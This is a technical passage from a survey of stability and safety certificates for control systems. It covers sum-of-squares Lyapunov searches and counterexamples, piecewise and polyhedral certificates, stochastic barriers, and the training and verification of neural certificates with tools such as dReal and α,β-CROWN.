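Because of this gap, a search can fail even when a valid certificate exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed a two-variable system for which V = (x² + y²)/2 changes at the rate V̇ = −M(x − 1, y − 1). V never increases. Its rate of change is zero at three states other than the target, but the system does not rest at any of them, so it is stable. The only valid quadratics are multiples of V, and −V̇ is not a sum of squares, so an SOS search over quadratics fails. A search at degree 4 succeeds.

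Raising the degree provably closes this gap for some systems. If V is a Lyapunov function, so is any power Vᵐ, which decreases at the rate m·Vᵐ⁻¹·(−V̇). A theorem by Scheiderer implies that, for homogeneous polynomials (those whose terms all have the same degree), this product becomes a sum of squares once m is large enough. Ahmadi and Parrilo used this to prove that if a homogeneous system has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function, it also has one that SOS programming can find, possibly of higher degree. They proved a similar result for two-variable systems under a mild extra condition and left the general case open.

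A failed search sometimes proves that no Lyapunov function of the given degree exists. A homogeneous polynomial in two variables reduces to a polynomial in one variable, the ratio of the two, so it is a sum of squares whenever it is nonnegative. For one such system, of degree 7, Ahmadi and Parrilo's search found nothing at degrees 2, 4 and 6, so no polynomial Lyapunov function of those degrees exists. The system's trajectories stretch out in eight directions, and the search succeeded at degree 8.

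### No degree is always enough

Every stable linear system has a quadratic certificate, but no fixed degree is enough for every stable cubic system. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe a family of stable cubic systems with only two variables whose certificates require arbitrarily high degree. Deciding whether a homogeneous cubic system is stable is also strongly NP-hard. Ahmadi (2011), in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*, infers that low-degree SOS certificates cannot always exist unless P = NP, because if they did, we could find them efficiently.

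A higher degree can be worse if one drops the lower-degree terms, as people often do for homogeneous systems. In the rounded-square example, when φ is below about 0.0267 radians (1.5 degrees), x⁴ + y⁴ is a valid certificate, but no polynomial with only degree-6 terms is.

### Sines, cosines and neural networks

SOS programming needs polynomials, and a pendulum's equations contain a sine. One can replace the sine with a Taylor polynomial or with upper and lower bounds, but there is also an exact way. Take the hanging pendulum of the previous section, with angle x₁ and velocity x₂, and give sin x₁ and cos x₁ names of their own, s and c. Then

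ds/dt = c x₂, dc/dt = −s x₂, dx₂/dt = −s − x₂, and s² + c² = 1.

Everything is now polynomial. The last equation also needs a multiplier, which can be any polynomial because s² + c² − 1 is zero at every real state, so the multiplier's sign doesn't matter.

The pendulum's energy, x₂²/2 + 1 − cos x₁, is not a polynomial in x₁, but it becomes one in the variables s = sin x₁ and c = cos x₁. Since s² + c² = 1, the energy equals ½(x₂² + s² + (1 − c)²), a sum of squares, and it changes at the rate −x₂². The substitution therefore lets us use the energy as a natural certificate, but it adds variables. Newton and Papachristodoulou treat their inverted pendulum this way.

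Neural controllers can be harder to describe with polynomials. A ReLU unit with input v and output w satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, and these conditions determine w exactly. No polynomial equation describes tanh, however, so one has to enclose it between bounds, which causes the same loss described in the previous section for quadratic constraints.

Newton and Papachristodoulou changed the network instead. In a pendulum controller with five layers of five tanh units, they replaced tanh(v) with 4v/(v² + 4), which satisfies the polynomial equation w(v² + 4) = 4v. Using Lyapunov functions of degree 4 in both cases, they certified a region of area 58 with the new units, compared with 0.94 with tanh.

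The difference is striking, but the two numbers belong to different controllers. The replacement follows tanh closely for small inputs and then falls back towards zero, while tanh levels off at 1. We cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the exact description and how much from the changed behaviour. Problem size is also a concern. If each of the 25 units counts as a variable alongside the two state variables, a Gram matrix for degree 4 is 406 by 406.

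### Stable systems with no polynomial certificate

For some stable systems no polynomial works, whatever its degree. Ahmadi's thesis contains a very simple one, which he found with Krstic and Parrilo:

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. It changes at the rate

V̇ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²),

which is negative everywhere else.

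A trajectory that starts at (k, k) shows why polynomials fail as Lyapunov functions for this system. While y is above 1, x grows, reaching e^(k−1) by the time y has fallen to 1. A trajectory from (10, 10), for example, passes through about (8103, 1). A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the later point. But as k increases, a polynomial grows only polynomially at (k, k) and exponentially at (e^(k−1), 1), so it is eventually larger at the later point. The exception is a polynomial that doesn't depend on x along the line y = 1. This can happen for only finitely many lines y = α, so Ahmadi covers that case by starting from (k, αk) and choosing α to avoid it. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) shows that ratios of polynomials fail for this system too.

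The obstacle here lies infinitely far from the target. Near the target, x² + y² decreases wherever y < 1, so it certifies every state within distance 1 of the origin. Peet proved more generally in 2009 that exponentially stable systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) cites this as the main positive case. Exponential stability means that the distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential, which holds near the target for any closed loop whose linear approximation there is stable.

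For systems like these, the difficulty is therefore the polynomial's degree. The known bounds on the degree depend on quantities such as the rate of convergence, which, as Ahmadi and Parrilo note, one cannot compute in general. The system above suggests how hard a region can be to certify. Any certified set that contains (10, 10) also contains the trajectory from there, so it must reach x = 8,103.

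Without exponential stability, polynomials can fail even next to the target. Ahmadi and El Khadir's second paper gives a two-variable example of degree 7 with rational coefficients. Its dynamics mix terms of different degrees, which left open Ahmadi and Parrilo's conjecture that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. In July 2026, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with

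dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³

dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro found the counterexample, and the proof has been checked in Lean. No counterexample could have fewer variables or a lower degree, because stable homogeneous systems with one variable or of degree below 3 all have quadratic certificates.

The reason for the failure shows up in polar coordinates, where

dr/dt = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1) and dθ/dt = r².

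The state turns steadily around the origin. Over each half-turn, its distance from the origin shrinks to about 4% of its starting value, but it can grow 34-fold along the way. The function r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) exactly cancels this swing and always decreases.

No homogeneous polynomial can fully offset the wave 5 cos 2θ. On the unit circle, such a polynomial is a function of θ, and the offset comes from its relative rate of change divided by its degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that, at every degree, the part of this quantity that oscillates at the wave's frequency has amplitude below 2. The steady inward drift makes room for an amplitude of at most 2 more, so the total falls short of 5. A further argument extends the result to all polynomials, even on a tiny neighbourhood of the origin. A ratio of polynomials does work. Ahmadi and El Khadir's theorem guarantees that such a ratio exists for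 every stable homogeneous system and that a semidefinite program can find one.

### Cheaper tests

Since the semidefinite program is the bottleneck, one option is to require Q to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it guarantees that Q is positive semidefinite, and a linear program can impose it, which makes the search faster. The resulting method is called diagonally dominant SOS, or DSOS.

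The test rejects many sums of squares. For the polynomial (x² − x − 1)² + 1, the last row of the Gram matrix requires 1 ≥ |t| + 1, so t must be 0, and then the middle entry is negative. Amorese and Lahijanian note that raising the degree does not always fix this kind of loss.

Their own linear program uses Bernstein polynomials. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomials of degree m are C(m, l)·xˡ(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ˡ for l = 0 to m. They are never negative there and add up to 1, so a polynomial written as a combination of them is never smaller than its smallest coefficient. For example, x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05, but its Bernstein coefficients at degree 2 are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the negative coefficient means the test can't prove that the polynomial is nonnegative. Rewriting it at degree 5 raises the smallest coefficient to 0. Cutting the interval in half instead raises the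 smallest coefficient on each half to 0.05, the true minimum.

In theory, Bernstein bounds tighten faster than SOS bounds are known to. Amorese and Lahijanian tested both, with 8 GB of memory, on barriers for noisy systems. They used SOS polynomials of twice the nominal degree to make the two classes comparable. The table gives the highest safety probability they proved with each method and the time it took.

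| Test | Bernstein | SOS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, simple | 0.997 in 68 s | 0.998 in 1.9 s |
| 2 variables, hard | 0.176 in 101 s | 0.412 in 14.5 s |
| 3 variables, simple | 0.732 in 18 s | 0.997 in 37 s |
| 3 variables, hard | 0 in 13 s | 0.298 in 91 s |

The linear program has simpler constraints but needs far too many of them. On the hard two-variable test, it had 93 unknowns and about 161,000 constraints, and finer settings ran out of time or memory. The comparison covers only two toy systems with linear dynamics, so the ranking could change on other systems, but the method itself causes the growth in constraints.

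Exploiting sparsity is a more promising way to shrink the problem when each variable interacts with only a few others. In a chain of n variables where each interacts only with its neighbours, one can restrict each square to two neighbouring variables. For degree 4, this replaces one large matrix with n − 1 matrices of side 6. With 100 variables, the number of distinct matrix entries falls from about 13 million to 2,079. The restriction can exclude some sums of squares, so it may add further conservatism.

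*Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) builds such programs into the training of neural networks. During training, the network outputs coefficients, a solver computes the best margin it can certify for them, and the gradient of that margin is used to adjust the network. The gradient takes little computation because, to first order, a small change in the objective's coefficients changes the optimal value as if the solution had stayed fixed. On a binary optimisation problem with 384 variables, the sparse version used 1.7 GiB of memory, compared with 164 GiB for a dense version. In a separate timing test, one large matrix was faster up to 64 variables, and the small blocks were faster from 96 onwards.

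The gains for control are modest so far. The largest systems in the Lyapunov tests are chains of eight oscillators and three coupled pendulums. On a single pendulum, training on the certified margin produced a certifiable controller in every run, with an average margin of 0.027. Training on sampled states also succeeded every time, with an average margin of 0.023, while training without a certificate succeeded in one run out of five. On two and three pendulums, even the controllers trained without a certificate passed the check afterwards.

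## What is gained by cutting the state space into pieces?

A polynomial certificate uses one formula everywhere, so changing a coefficient to improve the fit in one place also changes the certificate elsewhere. A piecewise certificate uses a separate, simple formula on each of many small regions. We can adjust it in one region without changing distant ones, and checking each region takes only elementary arithmetic, but there may be many regions to check.

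### Triangles

With two state variables, we can cover the region of interest with triangles that meet edge to edge and choose a value of V at every corner. On each triangle, exactly one function that is linear plus a constant matches the three corner values. Neighbouring triangles agree along their shared edge, so these functions form a continuous piecewise-affine function, which looks like a bowl with flat facets. If V is positive at the corners of a triangle, it is positive on the whole triangle.

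The decrease condition is harder to check. The gradient ∇V is constant on each triangle, so if the dynamics f were linear plus a constant there, ∇V·f would be largest at a corner and checking the three corners would be enough. When f curves, the check must allow for how far f can deviate from that form between the corners. Giesl, Hafstein and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions via Approximate Koopman Eigenfunctions*, note that an early version of the method lacked this allowance, so V could satisfy the condition at every corner and still increase along a trajectory inside a triangle.

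The hanging pendulum again serves as the example, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂. One triangle has corners (1, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1, 0.2), and V takes its corner values from the earlier quadratic (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². From (1, 0), V rises by 0.66 over a distance of 0.2 along x₁ and by 0.24 over the same distance along x₂, so ∇V = (3.3, 1.2) on the triangle.

| Corner | V | Velocity f | ∇V·f |
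|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.50 | (0, −0.841) | −1.010 |
| (1.2, 0) | 2.16 | (0, −0.932) | −1.118 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.74 | (0.2, −1.041) | −0.590 |

The sine is the only nonlinear term in ∇V·f on the triangle. Over an interval of width w, a function whose second derivative is at most M in absolute value stays within Mw²/8 of the straight line between its endpoints. Here M is at most 1 and w is 0.2, so the error is at most 0.005. The sine is multiplied by 1.2 in ∇V·f, which raises the error bound to 0.006. V therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.58 everywhere on the triangle.

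To search for V instead of checking a given one, treat the corner values as unknowns a, b and c, in the order of the table. The gradient is then ((b − a)/0.2, (c − a)/0.2), and the condition at the third corner becomes

(b − a) − 5.21(c − a) + 0.025m < 0,

where m is an extra unknown with m ≥ c − a and m ≥ a − c, so that it is at least |c − a|. Everything is linear in the unknowns. The same holds for every corner of every triangle, so a linear program can find all the values at once. If a smooth Lyapunov function exists, small enough triangles will work at any fixed distance from the target, provided they don't become too thin. The gradient of the facets approaches the true gradient as the triangles shrink, and halving their sides divides the allowance for curvature by about four.

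Giesl and Hafstein's team computed a smooth candidate without using the linear program, evaluated it at the 11,881 points of a grid, and checked the inequalities on the resulting 23,328 triangles. They report that checking given values is orders of magnitude faster than solving for them. The triangulation can therefore check candidates from any source, including a neural network. The 2025 paper *Local Dissipativity Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* adapts the error bounds to functions that measure a system's stored energy.

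Their check succeeded everywhere except in a very small area around the target, where the candidate is almost flat and facets of a fixed size reproduce its slope poorly. They recommend covering this area with a quadratic certificate for the system's linear approximation. Another remedy is to arrange the innermost triangles in a fan around the target, as in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023). Because each of these triangles has a corner at the target, V is shaped like a cone instead of a bowl. It can then fall at a rate proportional to the distance from the target, while the error from curvature shrinks with the square of that distance.

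### Polygons where no ellipse works

A polyhedral Lyapunov function has this cone shape everywhere. It is the largest of finitely many linear functions, V(x) = max cᵢ·x, and its level sets are polygons, or polyhedra when there are more variables. For linear systems, polygons need no allowance for curvature. Each point on an edge is a weighted average of the edge's two ends, and the velocity there is the same weighted average of the velocities at the ends. So if the velocity points into the polygon at every corner, it also points inwards along every edge.

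The pair of matrices from the section on quadratics, A₁ = [[−1, −1], [1, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, −10], [1/10, −1]], is stable under arbitrary switching. It has no common quadratic certificate, but it does have a polygonal one. To build the polygon, we start at any corner, draw an edge in the direction of whichever velocity points further outwards, and repeat from the end of that edge. True trajectories bend inwards, so each straight edge overshoots slightly. The worst-case spiral shrinks by 13% in each half-turn, which leaves some room for overshoot. If we switch matrices on the same two lines as the worst-case spiral and take equal time steps, 24 edges per half-turn overshoot too much, but 26 are enough to end up closer to the origin than we started. A small outward adjustment then closes the polygon, which has 52 corners. To check it, we test two velocities at each corner, or at half the corners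 if we use symmetry.

Every linear system that stays stable under arbitrary switching has a polyhedral certificate. To see why, let W(x) be the largest value that |x(t)|·exp(εt) reaches from the starting state x, over all ways of switching, with ε > 0 small enough to keep this finite. For a fixed switching pattern, x(t) depends linearly on the starting state, so |x(t)|·exp(εt) is a convex function of that state. W is the maximum of these convex functions, so W and the sets W ≤ c are also convex. Every trajectory moves strictly inwards through these sets. Polyhedra can approximate a convex set as closely as we like, and the strict inward motion leaves room for the approximation error.

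The number of corners depends on how close the system is to instability. If we replace 10 and 1/10 in A₂ with k and 1/k, the polygon needs ever more corners as k approaches the stability limit of about 11.3. A polynomial may need a higher degree instead.

*Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022) describes a search with no preset limit on the number of pieces. One set of linear programs fits a polyhedral function to a finite list of states, and another searches for a state where that function fails, to add to the list. If no function fits the list, none exists within the user's limits on how elongated the polyhedron may be and how much margin it must have.

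### Constants for noisy systems

For a noisy system, one can simplify the certificate further by making it constant on each piece. The hardest condition to check on a stochastic barrier B is that its expected increase per step is at most β. Checking this normally requires substituting the dynamics into B and averaging over the noise, which is manageable when the dynamics and B are both polynomials, but often not when either contains a neural network.

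Now divide the safe set into K cells and let B equal a constant bⱼ on cell j and 1 on every unsafe state. The expected value one step later becomes

b₁p₁ + … + b_K p_K + p_unsafe,

where pⱼ is the probability that the next state lies in cell j. There is no longer any formula for B to combine with the dynamics. All that remains is to find the probabilities of moving between cells.

These probabilities vary within a cell. In the random walk from the first section, each step has standard deviation 0.1 and the safe set ends at 1. In the cell from 0.9 to 1, the chance of stepping past 1 ranges from 16% at 0.9 to 50% at 1. If the last cell runs only from 0.99 to 1, the range narrows to between 46% and 50%. The method therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on each probability and requires the barrier to work for every combination within those bounds that adds up to 1. Some of these combinations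 may not match any actual state, which makes the method more conservative. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Baymler Mathiesen et al., 2026) computes the bounds automatically once the user chooses the half-width of the cells along each axis. For nonlinear dynamics, it works from affine upper and lower bounds on f in each cell.

For fixed constants, the worst case is easy to find. Suppose a cell has b = 0.1. The next state stays in the cell with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, moves to a neighbour with b = 0.4 with probability between 0.05 and 0.3, and is unsafe, with b = 1, with probability between 0 and 0.1. The worst case puts as much probability as possible on the highest values of b: 0.1 on unsafe states, 0.3 on the neighbour and 0.6 on staying. The expected value is then 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.28, so β must be at least 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.18.

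The remaining task is to choose constants that minimise η + βN, the bound on the probability of failure over N steps, when the probabilities always take their worst values. This is a minimax problem, and the unknown constants multiply the unknown probabilities. Mazouz and colleagues solve it in three ways:

- **Dual linear program.** For each cell, finding the worst probabilities is a linear program. Duality turns this maximisation into a minimisation with the same optimal value, and all the minimisations then merge into one large linear program. The answer is exact, but with 1,000 cells there are already about two million unknowns.
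- **Counterexamples.** One linear program chooses the constants using a short list of possible probabilities for each cell. A second step finds the worst probabilities for those constants and adds them to the list. This reaches the same optimum in finitely many rounds, but the lists can take up a lot of memory.
- **Gradient descent.** The bound on the failure probability is a convex function of the constants, so small downhill steps approach the optimum. This method scales best, but it is hard to know when to stop.

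Stopping gradient descent early gives a weaker bound, but the certificate is still valid because one can compute the exact worst-case β for any constants between 0 and 1.

Mazouz and colleagues also prove that, as the cells of a uniform grid shrink, the best bound from barriers that are constant on each cell becomes at least as good as the best bound from any continuous barrier. Their tests used from 64 cells, for a system with two variables, to 128,000, for one with eight. With eight variables, that is only about 4.3 cells per axis on average, and the proved safety probability was 0.56, compared with about 0.95 in simulation.

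### Neural controllers that come with their own pieces

A network of ReLU units is piecewise affine. If the machine it controls is also piecewise affine, so is the closed loop, and the affine model on each piece is exact. A network with 30 units, however, has 2³⁰, or about a billion, patterns of active and inactive units. Many of these never occur, but finding out which do is a large task.

A mixed-integer program avoids listing them. It is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Take a unit whose input v lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, and whose output is y = max(0, v). Give the unit a switch t that is either 0 or 1, and require

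y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ut, y ≤ v − l(1 − t).

If t = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ v, so y = v. If t = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The inequalities therefore describe the unit exactly, whereas the quadratic constraints of the earlier section also allowed outputs the unit never produces.

A solver can now look for the state at which V increases most in one step. If the largest change is negative, V decreases everywhere in the region. Otherwise the solver returns a state where V does not decrease. To search, the solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier and can only overestimate the increase. Then it fixes switches one at a time. Whenever the overestimate is negative, it discards every remaining pattern that agrees with the switches fixed so far, possibly millions at once. Tighter bounds l and u make the overestimates smaller and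 the search shorter.

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) alternates this check with a search for quadratics. Each state the solver returns gives a linear inequality that every valid matrix P must satisfy, so if the inequalities contradict one another, no quadratic certificate exists for that region. For a system with two state variables and a controller of three layers of ten units, the method found a certificate in ten rounds, with 9.8 seconds of solver time. The check left out a small box around the target, where the closed loop is linear and its stability follows from its eigenvalues. At the edge of this box, V fell by only about 7 × 10⁻⁷ in a step, which leaves little room for rounding error.

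Chen and colleagues then made the certificate piecewise as well, without having to list the pieces. They took V to be a quadratic function of the current and next states together. The next state is piecewise affine in the current one, so V is piecewise quadratic, with pieces determined by the closed loop, but it has only ten coefficients. This V decreased throughout their reference region, while the plain quadratic did so only on a copy of the region scaled down to 89% of its size. The solver took 51.4 seconds because the check covered two steps of the system and so contained the network twice.

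How long this method takes depends mainly on the controller. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of units in the network. In their formulation, the number of state variables did not by itself determine how hard the problem was to solve. A mixed-integer program may therefore suit a small network that controls a machine with many state variables, where a grid would be impractical, while a grid may be better for a large network with only two inputs.

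Schwan and colleagues also certified a network without giving it a Lyapunov function of its own. They started from a slower controller for a power converter, already known to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 in its output, and trained a network with two layers of 50 units to imitate it. They then used a mixed-integer program to show that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.073 in the region considered. Because this difference is within the tolerance, the slower controller's guarantee also covers the network, provided that a simple linear controller takes over near the target.

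### The price in cells

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 100ⁿ cells for n state variables. Cutting each cell into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, produces even more pieces. The usual method cuts a square into two triangles and a six-dimensional box into 6! = 720 simplices.

| State variables | Grid cells | Simplices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 6 × 10⁶ |
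| 6 | 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Storing one eight-byte number for each of the 10¹² cells takes eight terabytes, whereas a quadratic needs only 21 numbers.

Adaptive refinement is meant to avoid most of these cells by starting with a coarse grid and splitting only the cells where the check fails. This can greatly reduce the number of cells near the target of a Lyapunov function. Cells there need to be small compared with their distance from the target, so each ring around the target needs about as many cells as the next ring out, which is twice as wide. Ten rings reduce the unchecked radius by a factor of about a thousand. Achieving the same reduction with a uniform grid in two dimensions would multiply its number of cells by about a million. For a barrier certificate B that only has to decrease where B = 0, the check can skip every cell that this surface does not cross. In six dimensions with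 100 cells per axis, that still leaves roughly 100⁵, or ten billion, cells to check.

In the worst case, the slack is equally small everywhere, so every cell needs splitting and refinement saves nothing over a uniform fine grid. Halving a six-dimensional cell along every axis makes 64 cells, so ten rounds turn one cell into about 10¹⁸. No amount of splitting will make a false certificate pass, so a refinement program should also test individual states and reject the certificate if it finds one where the condition really fails. Mazouz and colleagues leave adaptive refinement of their piecewise-constant barriers for future work.

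### Reading a table of cells

A piecewise-constant barrier can be easy to check even when its table has thousands of rows. Each row involves one cell, its constant and its bounds on the probabilities, and a reader can recompute any row by hand. A short program can check all the rows in any order. Sorting them by slack also shows which cells limit the proof, which is hard to see from the coefficients of a degree-30 polynomial.

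Cutting the state space into pieces also makes some mistakes visible. In their tests with obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues set b = 1 on every cell that overlaps an obstacle. When there are two state variables, a reader can colour the cells by their constants and compare the picture with a map of the obstacles. If the specification omits an obstacle, the cells at its location may have a low constant instead of 1.

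With six variables, no single picture shows the whole table, and a two-dimensional slice can miss problems outside it. A reader who samples a few hundred rows is unlikely to notice one bad row among a million, or a gap that no cell covers. Only a program that goes through every cell can rule out these errors. The reader then has to trust that program and the code that computed the probabilities, instead of relying on the table's simple format.

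## How is a neural certificate trained and then verified?

A neural certificate is a neural network whose output serves as V or B. Even a small one contains too many numbers for a reader to check. For a pendulum with two state variables, Yang and colleagues used a network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 units, which has more than 450 parameters, while a quadratic would have three coefficients. Networks are attractive because a large enough one can approximate any continuous function, and gradient descent can train it without the convex structure that semidefinite and linear programs need. But training does not guarantee that the result is valid, so the proof depends entirely on the verifier.

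### Turning inequalities into a loss

Each condition on the certificate can be written as c(x) ≤ 0. For the condition that a Lyapunov function V decreases, c(x) is ∇V(x)·f(x). The penalty at a state x is max(c(x), 0), which is zero if the condition holds there and otherwise equals the size of the violation. Dawson and colleagues multiply each condition's average penalty by a weight, add up the results, and tune the weights by experiment. In their pendulum example, the weights range from 1 to 1,000.

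The penalty max(c, 0) falls to zero as soon as a condition barely holds, so training stops before it creates the slack that verification requires. Yarbrough and colleagues replace this penalty with the smooth function log(1 + e^(8c))/8, which is about 0.087 at c = 0 and 0.002 at c = −0.5, so gradient descent keeps pushing c down after the condition holds.

A certificate can also meet every condition but certify only a tiny region. To enlarge the region, Yang and colleagues pick states they want it to include and penalise any where V is above ρ, the level that bounds the region. They also penalise large weights, which makes the network easier to verify.

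ReLU networks have kinks where ∇V does not exist, so Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as tanh for continuous-time systems. In discrete time, the decrease condition only compares two values of V, so kinks are not a problem.

### Building conditions into the network

Instead of training V to be exactly zero at the target, one can choose a formula that guarantees it. Dawson and colleagues mention V = ω(x)ᵀω(x), where ω is a network with several outputs. This is never negative, but it may be positive at the target or zero somewhere else. Yang and colleagues use a formula that rules out both. With the target at the origin, it is

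V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁.

Here φ is an ordinary network, R is a matrix adjusted during training, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at the origin. Elsewhere the second term is positive, because εI + RᵀR is positive definite and so maps only the zero vector to zero. Two of the three Lyapunov conditions therefore hold for any weights, and the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

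A pure ReLU network must have a corner at the target, because V cannot have a strict minimum in the interior of a piece where it is linear. Yarbrough and colleagues fix the first layer's biases at zero so that all its creases run through the target. After each round of training, they shift the network's output to make V(0) exactly zero. The verifier still has to check that V is positive everywhere else.

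### The counterexample loop

Counterexample-guided synthesis adds the states where a certificate fails to its training data. Earlier methods found these states by running a slow verifier in every round. Yang and colleagues use gradient search instead. They start from many random states and move each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, pushing it back whenever it leaves the search region. This search can't prove that a certificate is valid, but it runs quickly on a graphics processor. The verifier only has to run at the end, after the search finds no more violations.

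Yarbrough and colleagues run their verifier in every round because it is fast and returns many counterexamples at once. In one round on a pendulum, it found 15. Before training resumes, an optimiser takes each state where V fails to decrease and moves it to the worst violation nearby.

The loop may never finish, because repairing V in one place can break it in another, and a poor starting point makes this more likely. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the loop on a cart that balances a pole and on a drone moving in a vertical plane. On its own, the loop never produced a usable certificate for either system. When they added a separate first stage of training, the resulting certificates passed gradient search on both systems in every run.

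With the first stage alone, every simulated trajectory reached the target, yet gradient search still found states where V did not decrease. The simulations tested the controller but not V, which must also be valid for the proof to hold.

### SMT solvers and the tolerance of dReal

An SMT solver checks a certificate condition, such as ∇V·f < 0 throughout the region, by searching for a state that violates it. If no such state exists, the condition holds. When all the functions are polynomials, solvers such as Z3 can decide this exactly. dReal also accepts sines, exponentials and tanh, but the user has to set a tolerance δ.

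dReal has two possible answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no bad state exists, so it amounts to a proof. "δ-satisfiable" means that a bad state exists once the inequalities are loosened by δ. The certificate may be wrong, or it may be correct with a slack of less than δ somewhere.

Suppose V is valid and falls at the rate |x|². The loosened question is whether any state has |x|² ≤ δ, and every state within √δ of the target does. With δ = 0.0001, dReal may therefore reject this certificate unless the user excludes a ball of radius 0.01 around the target. Yarbrough and colleagues report that, of two tools based on dReal, Fossil excludes a radius of about 0.0001 and LyZNet about 0.01.

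Verification with a general-purpose solver can be slow even for small systems, because the solver makes little use of a network's layered structure. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, dReal took almost 11 hours on a system with two state variables.

### Mixed-integer programs

The mixed-integer programs in the previous section encode ReLU units exactly, but they can represent only piecewise-linear functions, so curved dynamics need a piecewise-linear approximation.

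Yang and colleagues compared this approach with bound propagation, which the next part explains, on networks trained by an earlier method called DITL. For a pendulum, the mixed-integer check took 7.8 seconds and bound propagation took 11.3, mostly for start-up. With four state variables, the mixed-integer check took 448 seconds and bound propagation took 129. For a model aircraft with six, the times were 1,935 and 217 seconds.

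They also found a mistake in DITL's code for the aircraft. The check was meant to skip only a small cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in size, but it skipped every state where any one variable was that small. In a box that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, this leaves out 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47% of the volume, instead of one millionth. Both timings refer to the region that the faulty code checked. Even an exact solver can't catch this kind of mistake, because it checks only the states it is given. After DITL's developers fixed the code, their method could no longer complete training on this system.

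### Bound propagation on two neurons

Bound propagation takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed lower bound on a quantity that should be positive. If the bound is positive, the whole box passes. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the method. Let

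F(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3, for x between −1 and 1.

F is 0.3 for negative x and x + 0.3 for positive x, so it is never below 0.3. The task is to prove at least that F is positive.

The crudest method passes only ranges through the network. ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so F ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is loose because it combines ReLU(2x) = 0 with ReLU(x) = 1, which no single x can produce.

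Bound propagation avoids some of this loss by keeping x in the formula. It encloses each unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then for any α between 0 and 1,

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The first unit enters F with a plus sign, so a lower bound on F needs its lower line, 2αx. The second enters with a minus sign, so it needs the upper line, (x + 1)/2. Together they give

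F(x) ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.3 = (2α − 0.5)x − 0.2.

With α = 0, the right side drops to −0.7 at x = 1, no better than before. With α = 1, it drops to −1.7 at x = −1. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.2 everywhere. The tool tunes α automatically and takes the first letter of its name from this parameter.

The best bound is still negative, so the interval does not pass, and we split it at x = 0. On the left half both units are off, and F = 0.3. On the right half both are on, and F = 2x − x + 0.3 ≥ 0.3. Both halves pass, which completes the proof.

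This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. Smaller boxes give tighter lines, and more units stay on or off throughout a box, which makes those units exactly linear there. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that one can also split on a unit instead of the box, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. But the bound may not improve unless the calculation uses the condition that defines each case.

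Suppose the second unit is on, so that ReLU(x) = x, and take α = 1. The bound becomes x + 0.3, which is −0.7 at x = −1. But x ≥ 0 when this unit is on, so we can subtract βx for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound is 0.3. This multiplier is the β in the tool's name.

In a deeper network, the calculation works back from the output one layer at a time, replacing units with lines. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool accepts any formula built from operations with known linear bounds, including products, sines and tanh, so it can handle V, the controller and the dynamics as one function. It either verifies the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, which is the method's weak point.

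### Lipschitz bounds over a grid

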